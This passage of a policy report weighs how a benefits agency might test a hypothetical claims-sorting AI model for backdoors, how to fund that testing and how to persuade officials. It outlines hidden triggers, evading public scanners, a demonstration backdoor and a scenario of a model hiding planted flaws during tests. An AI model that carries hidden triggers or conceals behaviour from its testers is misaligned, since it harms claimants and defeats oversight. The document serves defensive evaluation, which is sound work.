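An outsider who poisons public text does not get the same protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that poisoned data can install only a trigger the model can learn, and that cryptography does not stop someone with the weights from reconstructing that trigger. The argument removes a theoretical obstacle to detection but does not provide a working detector. For ClaimSort, the proofs matter most if the attacker is Integrator A, Developer B or someone else with similar control over the weights.

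The agency may be able to disable such a backdoor without finding it. If ClaimSort's software rounded every amount before the model read it, an applicant could no longer hide a signature in the last digits, but could still hide one in the spelling of an address. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a related defence, adding random noise to the input, and warn that it works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

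### What a flag or a clean result means

Suppose that one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Among 100,000 models, the scanner would flag 90 backdoored models and 4,995 clean ones, so a flagged model would have about a 1.8% chance of being backdoored. An official might wrongly assume that the chance is 90%.

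| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, about 1.8%, are backdoored. False alarms far outnumber real detections because clean models are so much more common than backdoored ones. Of the 94,915 models the scanner clears, 10 are backdoored, or about 0.01%.

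A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but rarely enough to reject a supplier. If a second scanner with the same error rates also flags the model, the probability that the model is compromised rises to about 24%, assuming the scanners' errors are independent. They may well not be, because an accidental shortcut in a clean model could cause both scanners to flag it.

A scan is more useful if it identifies a suspected trigger. Testers can insert the phrase into a few hundred ordinary claims and see whether their queues change. A phrase that has no effect is still worth following up, because it may resemble the real trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the method's top results for one backdoored model were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the backdoor, but the real trigger was a marker containing the word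 "deployment".

The clean result cuts the risk from 0.1% to 0.01% only if the scanner catches 90% of backdoors, a rate researchers can measure only on backdoors they already have. Detection rates can fall sharply on other attacks, as they did for TrojAI's detectors and Khilar's method. In *EntropyScan* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, an older detector caught none of the models poisoned with one attack, while the study's new detector caught about 95%. An attacker can also download a public scanner and adjust the backdoor until the scanner misses it.

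If the scanner caught only 30% of the backdoors in use, a model that passed the scan would have a 0.07% chance of being backdoored, only slightly below the 0.1% chance before the scan. A capable attacker could reduce the detection rate further. The agency should therefore record a clean result as "no known type of backdoor found", along with the scanner's version and the date.

### The acceptance decision

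The authorising official has to decide despite this uncertainty. Banerjee and Aarne argue that testing may never give certainty about a model's integrity, and that users should also limit what a compromised model could do. The official has four main options.

| Decision | When it is reasonable |
| --- | --- |
| Accept | A compromised model could do only limited harm, and the checks have found nothing |
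| Accept with narrow permissions and logging | A compromise could do serious harm, but limits on the system would contain it |
| Use a second supplier as a cross-check | Wrong answers could do severe harm, and another model can do the same task |
| Reject | Testers have confirmed a trigger, the supplier cannot explain a mismatched file or refuses essential access, or nothing would contain the harm |

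ClaimSort fits the second option best. The agency could block ClaimSort's outgoing connections, send claims above a certain value to a clerk before payment, and log each claim with its assigned queue and the checksum of the model that assigned it. These limits would do little to stop a planted bias from sending honest claimants to fraud investigation. The agency could reduce that harm by having a clerk review every claim in the fraud queue within a few days, so that honest claimants face a short delay instead of weeks without money.

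Comparing ClaimSort with a second supplier's model would give more protection against the fraud backdoor. Suppose the second model also sorts the 400,000 claims that ClaimSort sends to fast payment, and each model makes ordinary errors on 3% of them. The models would disagree on about 24,000 claims, three times as many as the clerks now read. But those should include nearly all of the gang's 200 claims, compared with about four in the random sample, and a clerk would see them before they were paid.

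Comparing models works only if they are independent of each other. A competitor's product that also derives from B-Base 2 could share its backdoor, and both models would then give the same result on the fraudulent claims. The agency can check for shared origins in the lineage field of each bill of materials. NCSC-NZ notes that comparing several models is fairly complex and may not be practical for lower-risk systems.

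Whatever the official decides, the record should list the threats that the tests did not cover. For ClaimSort, these would include a backdoor in B-Base 2 with a trigger that nobody has guessed. The next official can then see that the agency knowingly accepted this risk.

### When an update needs a new test

NCSC-NZ recommends verifying and testing every new version before approving it for use. The amount of testing can depend on what changed.

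| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New weights, more fine-tuning or different compression | All the file checks and behavioural tests, plus any examination of the weights that the agency did before acceptance |
| New standing instructions or a new source of documents | Behavioural tests |
| New version of a software library | Malware scan and a short behavioural test |
| New tools or permissions for the same model | The threat ranking, the tests of what the system can do and the acceptance decision |
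| New screen layout only | A checksum comparison to confirm that the model has not changed |

The supplier's description of an update as "minor" is a poor guide to its risk, because fine-tuning on a few dozen poisoned examples would also look minor. Running the old and new versions side by side will not reveal a backdoor unless one of the claims used in the comparison contains the trigger.

An agency cannot compare checksums for a hosted service, but it can keep a private set of test inputs and run them regularly. If the answers shift without explanation, the agency should ask the supplier why and, if the system is important enough, retest it fully. NCSC-NZ adds that the reference data needs protection, because an attacker who altered it could make a compromised model look normal. General monitoring of inputs and outputs may also reveal anomalies that the tests missed.

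Sometimes an unchanged model needs a new test. If researchers report a backdoor in B-Base 2 or release a better scanner, the agency should retest its saved copy of the approved version of ClaimSort.

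## Why verification lacks a budget

Someone has to pay for the tests that ClaimSort needs, and everyone who could pay has a reason to leave it to someone else.

Senior officials judge a programme manager mainly on whether the system works and arrives on time. A search for backdoors might delay ClaimSort by a month. If the testers find nothing, the manager has a late project and little to show for it. If they find something, the manager may have to start the purchase again. The harm from skipping the search might not appear for years, and the manager may have left the job by then.

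Integrator A gains little from searching for a backdoor because the agency can't easily tell a thorough search from a careless one. Both usually find nothing, and the careless one is cheaper. If a search did find a backdoor in B-Base 2, Integrator A would lose its product, and Developer B has even more to lose. Banerjee and Aarne note that a developer that cannot remove a poisoned behaviour may have to restart the training run, which they call "financially catastrophic". They conclude that market incentives alone are unlikely to fund the research and engineering that AI integrity needs.

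### One agency's test helps every other buyer

Economists call something a public good if many people can benefit from it at once and it is hard to exclude those who didn't pay. A finding about a widely used model nearly fits this definition. Suppose that 20 agencies use products built on B-Base 2, that thoroughly examining its weights costs $500,000, and that the result is worth $100,000 to each agency. The examination is worth $2 million in total, four times its cost, but an agency that paid for it alone would be $400,000 worse off. Each agency does better by waiting for another to pay, so nobody examines the model.

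The agencies could share the cost at $25,000 each, but they would first have to identify one another, which is hard because the federal inventory has no field for the underlying model's name.

Some of the testing doesn't have this problem. Running the agency's own past claims through the compressed version of ClaimSort helps hardly anyone else, so the agency has good reason to pay for it. The problem is worst for examining the weights of popular models, which is also some of the most expensive work.

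### How suppliers pay for cloud security checks

The government has tried to solve the same problem for cloud services. Since 2011 it has used the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which is meant to let agencies rely on a single security review. FedRAMP covers things like encryption, not what a model has learned, but it is an obvious template for shared AI testing.

Under FedRAMP, the supplier hires and pays an outside assessor. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported how this worked for GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that in 2020 two assessors working for Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told the programme that they could not get the information they needed. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share confidentially any criticism they were unwilling to raise with their clients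 or put in official reports. People who had worked with the programme said the practice exposed problems the government might otherwise have missed, but also undermined the purpose of independent assessors.

GSA, which houses FedRAMP, replied that the system "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. It said assessors should report problems formally so the supplier can fix them. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. Microsoft said it had cooperated and knew of no private channel.

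Having suppliers pay their assessors does have advantages. Taxpayers don't pay the assessor directly, the number of assessors can grow with demand, and those who do poor work can lose their accreditation. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective plan that could have led to that. But accreditation only disciplines assessors if somebody has time to check their work. FedRAMP now has roughly two dozen employees and a $10 million annual budget, its lowest in a decade. ProPublica found in a separate investigation that the Defense Department also relies on assessors whom the supplier hires and pays.

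The review of GCC High also shows why the timing of a check matters. By October 2023, FedRAMP staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions, but still lacked diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted the data. Microsoft says that it provided comprehensive documentation and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. FedRAMP ended the review, then restarted it under a new director. The new team reported a "lack of confidence" in assessing the product's overall security.

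FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway in December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. The Justice Department had deployed it in 2020 and pressed for approval. The official who chose to deploy it would have taken the blame for a serious hack, and pulling out would have been costly. An agency that deploys ClaimSort before paying for the tests would face the same pressure to accept whatever the testers found.

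### Near-free offers of AI

Setting aside a share of each contract to fund testing doesn't work when the supplier charges almost nothing. On a $4 million order for ClaimSort, 2% would provide $80,000. But in August 2025, GSA announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency for a year, under one of several cut-price agreements with AI companies, and 2% of that is 2 cents. A liability cap of 25% of the order, as in GSA's autumn clause, would be 25 cents.

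A very low price may also reduce scrutiny, since a $1 purchase gives the budget office nothing to question. Dudley compares the AI agreements to Microsoft's response to cyberattacks on the government in the early 2020s, when the company pledged $150 million in technical services and offered government customers a "free" security upgrade. Dudley concludes that free offers still carry costs. An agency that accepts a nearly free model still has to test it, train its staff and perhaps eventually move them to another product.

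It makes more sense to base the testing budget on the harm a compromised model could do than on the model's price. A compromised model used in GenAI.mil could affect well over a million people, whatever the department paid for it.

### What CAISI can afford

CAISI is the natural body to test popular models on behalf of every agency, but it has very little money. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the fiscal year 2026 agreement, which set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work and allowed up to $10 million of it for CAISI. By Denford and colleagues' count, the government committed an average of about $2.9 billion a year under new AI contracts between September 2023 and March 2026. That $10 million is about a third of 1% of the yearly average, and it also has to fund CAISI's work on things other than tampering.

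ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Staff have left, and the centre has no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, so other buyers benefit less from the tests it does run.

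Congress has not settled the budget for fiscal year 2027, which began in October. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) sets out the president's request and the House's figures. The Senate figure comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covers a separate bill that would give CAISI a basis in law.

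| Proposal | Amount | For | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| President's request | $28 million, up from $11 million | CAISI | Awaiting Congress |
| House science committee's bill | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | CAISI | Passed the committee in June 2026 |
| Amendment to that bill | $100 million a year | CAISI | Its sponsor withdrew it |
| House spending bill | $1.3 billion | All of NIST | Not final |
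| Senate spending bill | $1.1 billion | All of NIST | Not final; the committee's summary has no figure for CAISI |

The science committee's bill would only authorise spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill. The government is currently funded by a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

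Even $28 million might not pay for many backdoor searches. Gates and Szakal list three planned tasks: testing commercial AI for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, analysing leading Chinese models and vulnerabilities, and tracking AI progress. These could include a search for backdoors, but Gates and Szakal don't mention one.

### What testing might cost

Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the science committee's bill, called $20 million a year "insufficient" but acknowledged that nobody can yet say exactly how much CAISI needs. An agency planning to test a single system can at least roughly estimate the cost from the work involved.

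The table uses published amounts of work and two invented prices, $150 for an hour of a specialist's time and $1 for a million tokens of model use. It assumes each query takes 500 tokens.

| Work | Amount | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for a one-token trigger, on the scale of the ToxScreen experiment | 3.6 million queries | $1,800 |
| The same search for a two-token trigger | 86 billion queries | $43 million |
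| Trial round of the exercise to find deliberate underperformance in five models | 40 hours | $6,000 |
| FedRAMP's review of GCC High up to October 2023 | 480 hours | $72,000 |

The prices could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, but how thorough a search the agency wants matters more. Making the trigger one token longer multiplies the cost by 24,000, so no realistic budget would cover a complete search by trial and error. The hours are also low estimates, since FedRAMP spent 480 hours without finishing its review, and that figure excludes work by the assessors and the Justice Department. Before asking for money, the agency should get quotes from testing firms that state the hours and access each test requires.

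A well-funded attacker can spend far more. Banerjee and Aarne propose three levels of security standards for AI developers, each meant to withstand attackers with greater resources. Attackers at the lowest level, such as criminal groups, have up to $1 million and about ten experienced people. A standard operation by a capable foreign intelligence agency has up to $10 million and about 100 people for a year, and a top-priority state operation may have close to $1 billion.

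One standard state operation could therefore cost as much as CAISI's entire annual budget. Defenders don't have to spend as much as attackers, but a benefits agency is unlikely to defeat such an operation by testing alone.

### Who could pay

| Route | What it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A line in the programme's budget | Tests of the system as the agency will use it | The manager can cut it when the project runs late |
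| A charge on suppliers | Regular audits of companies with large sales | A conflict of interest if the supplier chooses the auditor |
| A shared government testing service | Models that many agencies use | Little money, and possible political pressure |
| Research programmes | Better ways to find or contain a compromise | No help with this year's purchase |

Funding verification through a line in the programme budget gives the agency the most control. The budget office could reduce the temptation to spend the money on other things by keeping it separate until the authorising official confirms that the tests are done. The agency would still have to request the money about 18 months ahead, and without a way to share results, several agencies could pay to examine the same model.

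Suppliers can pay for audits without choosing their own auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect a fee from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit manage a shared fund and define who qualifies as an assessor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government would set safety standards and licensed private organisations would compete to check whether AI systems met them. Companies might favour a lenient organisation if they could choose which one checked their systems.

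Fathom's scheme would also be voluntary, so a supplier with something to hide could stay out. Agencies could deal with this by buying only from companies that take part. Suppliers would probably pass some of the cost on to buyers, but that seems fair if the buyers benefit.

A shared government service deals most directly with the public-good problem, because taxpayers pay once and every agency can use the result. Suppliers may like it too, as OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. But agencies must be able to trust the results. Two former officials said the White House recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear this could lead the centre to change or play down findings to suit the technology industry, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. A company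 in a dispute with the administration, as Anthropic is, might also doubt that it would get a fair test.

Banerjee and Aarne want the government to pay for red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a company's systems to find weaknesses. They cite as a precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team simulated attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure using only publicly available tools. The exercise exposed such poor defences that it led to the formation of what became US Cyber Command.

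The AI exercises would have two parts, because few teams are expert in both hacking and machine learning. Intelligence agency teams would try to break into the computers that hold training data and models. Specialist security firms would start with some access and try to poison a model, using copies of the training systems to avoid ruining a real training run. Banerjee and Aarne admit that the copies may not be realistic enough and that they are unsure how to test poisoning at the pretraining stage.

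The programme would start with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in its second year. By the third year, it could become mandatory for leading AI developers that have critical infrastructure status or federal contracts above a certain value. A threshold based on contract value could miss a company that charges almost nothing for its product, so the number of government users might be a better measure.

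These exercises would show whether a developer is likely to notice an attack, but not whether the benefits agency's existing copy of B-Base 2 is clean. They also focus on leading developers, so Integrator A would probably never take part.

Banerjee and Aarne propose three longer-term programmes at the government's advanced research agencies, such as IARPA, which ran TrojAI. One would look for better ways to detect compromised models, another would secure the computers used to train and run them, and the third would develop ways to get useful work from models that nobody fully trusts. They suggest part-time posts and an office in the San Francisco Bay Area to attract experts who won't leave their jobs or move east. They don't estimate the cost of these programmes or of the red-team exercises.

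The most sensible split is probably for central funds to pay for research and for tests of widely used models, while each programme pays to test its own system. The benefits agency would then test ClaimSort's fine-tuning, compression and permissions, and rely on a shared report for B-Base 2.

### Whether testing would cost too much

The strongest objection to more testing is that delay does harm too. If ClaimSort would get money to claimants faster, each month of testing makes some of them wait longer. Delay can also harm security when the old system is less secure. The Justice Department saw the cloud as an improvement on the government's older data centres, which it would have had to keep using while it waited for FedRAMP.

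Congress addressed this concern when it instructed the Defense Department to write a framework of security rules for AI contractors. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Secretary to weigh the reduction in security risks against any slowdown in AI development and deployment. The department must also identify what resources the framework needs and how to fund it.

Earlier experience suggests this could take a while. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) points to the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors, which began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2020. The department finalised the scheme only in autumn 2025, when many contractors were still unprepared.

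Testing can also shut out small suppliers, because much of its cost is the same whatever the contract's size. A $72,000 review adds 0.7% to a $10 million contract but 36% to a $200,000 one. If small companies give up on government work, agencies may come to depend on fewer models, so a single compromise would reach more agencies. An agency would also have more trouble finding an independent second model to check the first.

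These are good reasons to match the amount of testing to the possible harm, and to use public money to test models that many suppliers share. A small integrator would then pay only to test its own changes. The agency can also set a deadline for each review and decide in advance what happens if the supplier doesn't provide the evidence in time. Some checks, such as comparing ClaimSort's checksum every night, cost almost nothing and delay no claims.

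## Putting the case for verification to people who are not engineers

Most of the people who decide whether ClaimSort gets tested will never have examined a model. Suppose the agency's security team wants $400,000 (an invented figure) for the tests. The programme manager must make room in the schedule, the budget officer must find the money, and the agency head must settle any disagreement. If the agency needs a new law or a larger appropriation, the team must also convince legislative staff.

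### What each audience can approve

| Audience | What they can approve | What they are likely to ask | Evidence that answers it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programme manager | Time in the schedule and a line in the programme's budget | How long will this take, and what if you find something? | A test plan with a deadline and an agreed response to each result |
| Budget officer | The amount the agency requests, and whether to keep it separate | Why this amount, and what would half of it buy? | Quotes from testing firms and a break-even calculation |
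| Agency head | A later launch, or written acceptance of the risk | What could happen to the people we serve, and could I defend my decision afterwards? | One consequence from the threat table, and the gap in the existing checks |
| Legislative staff | Nothing directly, but they draft bills, spending instructions and hearing questions | What do you want us to write? | A page of explanation and a short draft text |

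A programme manager may fear a vague warning more than a confirmed backdoor, because a vague warning could hold up the project for months. The team can agree in advance that a suspected trigger will delay the launch by at most two weeks unless testers confirm it.

Budget officers have a harder comparison to make, and the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) lists some of the reasons. Nobody sees the savings from preventing an attack, the chance of a breach is extremely uncertain, and the person who controls the budget is often not the person responsible for security.

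How a request presents its benefits also matters. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked 191 federal employees from 22 agencies the most they would pay for hypothetical government programmes. When a programme's impact doubled, their valuation rose by only about 33%. Showing two programmes side by side made valuations 79% more responsive to impact, and converting the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected made them 60% more responsive.

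ClaimSort handles a million claims a year, so the tests would cost 40 cents per claim in the first year. The team could put that figure beside the cost per claim of another security project. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and Improving How Policymakers Respond to Program Impact*, the government's own summary of the experiment, also suggests making funding decisions together on one day. Only 13% of the employees invited to the experiment took part, and they weren't spending real money. The two aids made people more sensitive to impact, not more generous, so they could hurt a weak proposal.

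Legislative staff have very little time for any one subject. In *Speaking to congressional staffers about AI risk*, someone who had met many of them reports that they wanted proposed solutions, preferably with a short draft bill, and were annoyed by people who brought only a new problem. Records from a research service that worked with ten congressional offices on social policy suggest a similar preference. According to *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, 37% of the offices' requests were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem and 23% were for summaries of its causes.

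Staff may also take "AI security" to mean preventing data leaks. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that one member at a congressional roundtable in April 2026 worried that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots. The team should explain early that ClaimSort could keep every file secret and still refer the wrong people for fraud investigation.

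A Senate bill shows what staff can write once they understand the problem. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would require companies with Defense Department AI deals of $100 million or more to report who can access their model weights and disclose suspected incidents affecting a model's integrity. Companies would have 72 hours to disclose national security incidents, and would have to confirm at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. The bill would not help the benefits agency, and its threshold is again based on contract value instead of the number of people a system affects.

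### A consequence in terms of the agency's work

An agency head can do little with the statement "ClaimSort has inadequate model integrity assurance", even though it is accurate. Engineers can describe the same gap as a failure of the agency's main job: "Someone could make ClaimSort send honest claimants to fraud investigation, and those claimants would wait weeks for their rent money."

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) divides a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, a common formula from national security. For ClaimSort, the threat might be a bribed worker at Subcontractor C, the vulnerability is that nobody reviews the worker's examples, and the consequence is the late rent money. An official who doubts one part can question it without rejecting the rest.

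There is some evidence that officials respond to this kind of message, though most of it measures attention. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which emotional and threat-based language, economic evidence about the legislator's own state, and signs of local relevance made legislators more likely to look at emailed research.

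Scott and colleagues' own trial covered about 4,050 state legislators on health committees. Three-quarters of them, chosen at random, received up to 75 emails over about a year, each linking to a short, timely summary of research. These legislators published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language. An earlier trial that Scott and colleagues cite measured something closer to approving money, though still not the same. Legislators who got a non-partisan technical briefing on a bill were 60% more likely to support it.

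Experiments in Brazil, reported in *How Research Affects Policy*, also found that municipal leaders wanted research findings and changed their beliefs in response. But those findings were about early childhood programmes, which researchers had already evaluated in four comparable trials. There is no similar set of trials of backdoor testing in a benefits office to show an agency head.

### Demonstrations, exercises and past incidents

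In April 2026, researchers from the Department of Homeland Security let House members question AI models stripped of their safeguards. Representative Andrew Garbarino asked one how to kidnap a member of Congress. It answered in under three seconds, according to *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of 'jailbroken' AI* (Nickel, 2026). Another member called the session "really scary".

The demonstration clearly made an impression, but the report doesn't mention any change in a vote or a budget. The demonstration also didn't involve compromised components, because whoever removed the safeguards did so openly. An agency that wants to show why ClaimSort needs testing has to demonstrate a hidden change.

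The team could fine-tune a spare copy of ClaimSort to send any claim containing a certain harmless phrase to fast payment. On an isolated computer, the team would run two invented claims through the copy, identical except for that phrase, and then give the copy the usual accuracy test, which it would probably pass. The demonstration takes five minutes to watch and shows that someone with access to the fine-tuning can plant a backdoor that the agency's usual test can miss. The team should say that it planted the backdoor itself and has found nothing wrong with the real ClaimSort.

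A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which officials work through an invented emergency. The organiser might announce that researchers have found a backdoor in B-Base 2, then ask which of the agency's systems use it, who can switch them off, and how many clerks could sort claims by hand. If nobody knows, the officials can see for themselves that the agency is unprepared. However, these gaps mostly justify better lists, logs and staffing, so the exercise may do little to secure funding for testing. None of the experiments above tested a tabletop exercise, so how well it persuades people is a matter of judgement.

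Real incidents get attention faster than invented ones. In 2026, an OpenAI test set off an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, from the privacy association IAPP, reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent a letter asking 16 questions about the attack and OpenAI's response. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that former officials and security experts saw similar paths into government networks through old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI.

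This incident does not support a request for backdoor testing, because nobody is known to have tampered with the model beforehand and a search for triggers would not have prevented the attack. In 2024, an AI library installed cryptocurrency-mining malware. That incident is less dramatic but more relevant, and it supports spending on file and library checks. The case for backdoor tests has to rely mainly on experiments.

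### Legal duties and audit findings

If ClaimSort is a high-impact use, citing OMB's testing requirement can quickly settle the argument, because the programme manager can't treat it as optional. But a request that relies on that requirement alone may produce only an accuracy test and a completed form.

Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System*, modelled a similar problem. Japan's government plans to rate companies' security, with three stars for a self-declaration confirmed by security experts and four for certification by an outside body. In their simulations, large subsidies for reaching three stars could weaken the incentive to reach four. Companies then settled at the lower level, which Kanai and Matsuura call the "checkbox compliance trap". This result comes from a mathematical model rather than from observed company behaviour. Still,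 the team can reduce the same risk by naming the tests it wants and treating the legal duty as the minimum.

An audit finding is more specific, because it describes a gap in the agency's own systems. Legislative staff can request an audit from the Government Accountability Office, one of the support bodies described in Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. An auditor's report carries more weight than a complaint from the team seeking funding, but it will often come after the agency has bought the system and has worse options.

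### Putting a number on the risk

Officials often avoid stating probabilities as numbers because they fear a precise figure will make a guess look scientific. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested whether this fear was justified in a study of 407 national security officials. The officials read fictional proposals, such as a hostage rescue, that gave the chances either in words like "likely" or as percentages.

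The percentages did not make them more willing to act. In one group of 199, support for the rescue was 5.33 out of 7 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting to gather more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. In the other group, which read about three kinds of operation, numbers made almost no difference to average support. These results are mildly encouraging because a request for testing is also a request to gather information first, although approving a budget is quite different from approving a raid.

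Officials did worse when they had to estimate probabilities themselves, because using numbers increased their overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found the same overconfidence in 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they rated as 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and those they rated as 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements. These were quick survey answers, and officials would presumably take more care over a real decision. Even so, the average of everyone's guesses in a meeting about the chance that ClaimSort is compromised would be a poor basis for a budget.

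Two people can understand a word like "unlikely" quite differently. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people better understood vocabularies based on evidence of how readers interpret each term than the official ones used by intelligence agencies and climate scientists. The safest practice is probably to give both the word and the number, and to say where the number came from.

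### Banerjee and Aarne's opening scenario

The hypothetical coding agent case is a good piece of persuasion. Banerjee and Aarne tell the story first and define AI integrity afterwards. A reader who has never heard of weights can follow the story and retell it. García Martínez, who briefed British parliamentarians for the campaign group ControlAI, considers that essential in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, because politicians have to explain their position in their own words. A third of the parliamentarians briefed publicly supported the campaign, but without a comparison group it is hard to tell how much the style of explanation contributed.

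The story vividly shows how fast one supplier's failure can spread and how much the recovery could cost. In it, government and industry end up rewriting years of software.

A lot has to go right for the attackers, though:

- A handful of coding agents write nearly all new code, about 95% of it at top American technology companies.
- The spies break into the AI company and stay there unnoticed.
- Their planted text gets into the training data and teaches the model a complicated habit.
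- The model hides the habit during the company's own tests.
- The flaws look like ordinary mistakes for nine months.
- The spies find and use those flaws in other organisations' software before anyone fixes them.

The assumption about coding is probably the safest. Banerjee and Aarne note that the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. Planting the habit is much more doubtful. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning public training data a "spray and pray" operation with uncertain outcomes. Knowing how the filter works helps the spies get their text through, but doesn't guarantee what the model will learn from it.

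They also acknowledge in a footnote that a trigger as broad as "American code" might go off too often and reveal that the model is compromised. The spies could instead require two triggers at once, which would be harder to discover. A secret phrase would also be harder to discover, but they would need insiders at each target to plant it in the target's files.

If each of the six steps has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole story has about a 12% chance (0.7⁶). At 50% each, the chance is about 1.6%. These figures are invented, but they show how a sequence of plausible events can be unlikely as a whole. But attackers have other routes, such as an insider who poisons the later stages of training, so the chance of some serious compromise is higher than the chance of this particular one.

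The scenario is a poor argument for testing ClaimSort. A budget officer could reasonably ask whether the proposed tests would have caught the coding agent, and the answer is "probably not", since even the AI company took nine months to find the problem. The scenario is a better argument for research, for sharing information about compromised models, and for recording which code an AI agent wrote.

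### A break-even calculation for ClaimSort

A break-even calculation lets officials decide whether to fund the tests without knowing how likely a compromise is. The team works out how likely a compromise would have to be for the tests to pay for themselves.

All the figures here are invented. Testing costs $400,000. A compromise would cost the agency and its claimants $60 million over the life of the contract. The tests catch 40% of compromises, and catching one avoids only 80% of the loss because some harm and expense would remain.

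If the chance of a compromise is *p*, the tests save an average of *p* × 0.4 × 0.8 × $60 million, or *p* × $19.2 million. They pay for themselves if that exceeds $400,000:

*p* > 0.4 / (0.4 × 0.8 × 60) ≈ 2.1%

The budget officer then has to judge only whether a system like ClaimSort has more than about a 1 in 48 chance of being compromised. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 20 should approve the tests, but someone who thinks it is 1 in 1,000 should not, because the tests would then save an average of only $19,200. At that probability, a compromise would have to cost $1.25 billion to justify the tests.

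False alarms and a lower detection rate both raise the break-even point. If each false alarm costs $1 million in investigation and delay, and the tests wrongly flag a share *f* of clean systems, the break-even point becomes (0.4 + *f*) / (*d* × 0.8 × 60 + *f*), where *d* is the detection rate.

| Detection rate | No false alarms | 5% of clean systems flagged | 30% of clean systems flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
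| 40% | 2.1% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 4.7% | 7.1% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 13.7% |

Halving the detection rate doubles the threshold, while a 5% false-alarm rate hardly changes it. The budget officer should therefore ask how the team arrived at a detection rate of 40%. If the figure comes from a scanner's score on published backdoors, a capable attacker could reduce it to 10% or less.

Officials can also use the calculation to work out what half the money would buy. Suppose the first $50,000 pays for file checks and tests on past claims, which together catch 20% of compromises, and the other $350,000 pays for specialists to study the weights, which catches a further 20%. The checks and tests pay for themselves if the chance of a compromise is above 0.5%, but the specialists do so only above 3.6%. An official who puts the chance at 2.5% should therefore buy only the cheaper checks and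 tests, even though the whole package appears to pay for itself above 2.1%.

The $60 million is also open to challenge, because it has to include harm to people who lose their homes as well as stolen money, and officials will disagree about how to value that harm. The team should list each item in the total so that the agency head can change one and see the effect.

### The 37% limit on security spending

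A budget officer who has read about cybersecurity may bring up another rule, that an organisation should spend no more on security than about 37% of its expected loss. Expected loss is the chance of a successful attack multiplied by the damage it would do. The rule comes from a 2002 model by Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, accounting professors at the University of Maryland.

The model assumes that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the risk by less than the one before. Suppose the expected loss is *E*, and that spending *z* dollars reduces it to *E*e^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how well the money works. The best amount is the point at which the last dollar saves exactly one dollar:

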